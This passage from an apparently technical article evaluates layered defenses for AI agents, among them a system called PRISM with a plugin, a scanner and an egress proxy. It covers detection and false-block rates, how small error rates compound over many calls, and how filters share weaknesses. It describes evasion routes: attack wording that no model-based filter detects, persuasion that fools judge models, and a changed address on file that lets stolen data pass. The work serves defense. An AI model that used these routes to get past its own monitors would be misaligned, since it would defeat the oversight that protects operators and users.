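| Plugin and scanner | 54.5% | 13.9% | 0.178 ms | 12.5 s |
| Full PRISM | 95.5% | 13.9% | 1.8 ms | 15.8 s |

The proxy seems to contribute by far the most, but it would have looked much less useful if the test set had contained more poisoned documents and fewer calls to forbidden tools. Its rules stopped 18 more attacks, and the test set contained exactly 18 cases of tool misuse, such as these calls, which no other layer was meant to stop. On the other 62 cases, the full version did no better than the plugin and scanner together.

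The scanner's gain is smaller, but it caught more attacks and also cleared some harmless cases that the plugin had blocked. Most cases never reached the language model and finished in milliseconds, but at least one in twenty took more than 12 seconds. Li calls the results preliminary, and the delays come from a test program rather than a working deployment.

### Small error rates over many calls

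Full PRISM wrongly blocked 5 of 36 harmless cases. A much lower rate can still disrupt long tasks, because every call gives the controls another chance to make a mistake. If each call has a probability $f$ of a false block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a control wrongly blocks 1% of calls, a 30-call task has a $1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$ chance of at least one false block. With five such controls checking every call, the chance would rise to about 78%. It would stay at 5% only if all the controls together wrongly blocked no more than about 0.17% of calls.

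Published error rates are mostly higher than that. Aegis, the rule-based checker, wrongly blocked 1.2% of harmless calls. At that rate, a 30-call task would have about a 30% chance of being interrupted. Claude Code's two-stage judge had an error rate of 0.4%, which would make the chance about 11%.

False blocks tend to cluster, as Aegis's did on database queries, so these figures probably overstate the number of tasks affected. A blocked call also doesn't always make the task fail, since the agent may find a permitted way to finish it.

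The controls also take time to run. Fixed rules add milliseconds, while the sanitizer tested by Bhagwatkar and colleagues roughly tripled running time. A company can avoid much of this delay by running the fixed rules first and calling a model only for cases the rules don't settle. Some controls save some of that time elsewhere, as Anthropic's sandbox did by cutting permission prompts by 84%, while others give staff more work by raising false alarms.

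### Layers that miss the same attacks

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect both to miss only 1%. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

The last term is the share of attacks that $B$ misses among those that get past $A$. It equals $B$'s ordinary miss rate only if the two filters fail independently.

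Suppose 8% of attacks use wording that no current language model detects as an attack. Three model-based filters all miss those, and each also misses about 2.2% of the rest, for a total miss rate of 10% per filter. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 0.1% of attacks getting past all three filters. The true figure is just over 8%, about 80 times as many, and a fourth filter of the same kind would hardly change it. Attackers can also learn which wording works and use it every time, so the share of attacks that use it would grow.

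NVIDIA's testers found that the same few methods of persuasion defeated two defenses that rely on a model's judgment. Companies often told the agent in its prompt to avoid risky behavior, and some added a second model to check its inputs or outputs. NVIDIA recommends newer models as judges, since they are harder to manipulate, but expects a patient expert to get past nearly all of them.

Two layers that an operator counts as separate defenses can turn out to be the same one. For example, PRISM's scanner reuses the text rules when its language model is unavailable. In one test without the model, the rules and the scanner each classified 15 of 30 texts correctly. The scanner also skips the model when the rules give a text a very high score, so the model cannot correct the rules' highest-scoring false alarms.

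Controls written in ordinary code can share a weakness too. On the support desk, the `send_email` policy and the mail server both compare the recipient with the address on file. They run on different machines, so one could keep working if the other crashed, but both will let stolen data through if a stranger gets that address changed.

Controls work better together when they fail for different reasons. Clever wording can fool the sanitizer but not a rule that compares two addresses. A changed address can defeat that rule, but it doesn't help an attacker get data past the egress proxy. To check a pair of controls, the company can run the same attacks against each one alone and count how many of the attacks that got past the first also got past the second. If the second control misses half of those but only a tenth of all the attacks, the two share a weakness, and the money for a third filter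 of the same kind would be better spent on removing access.
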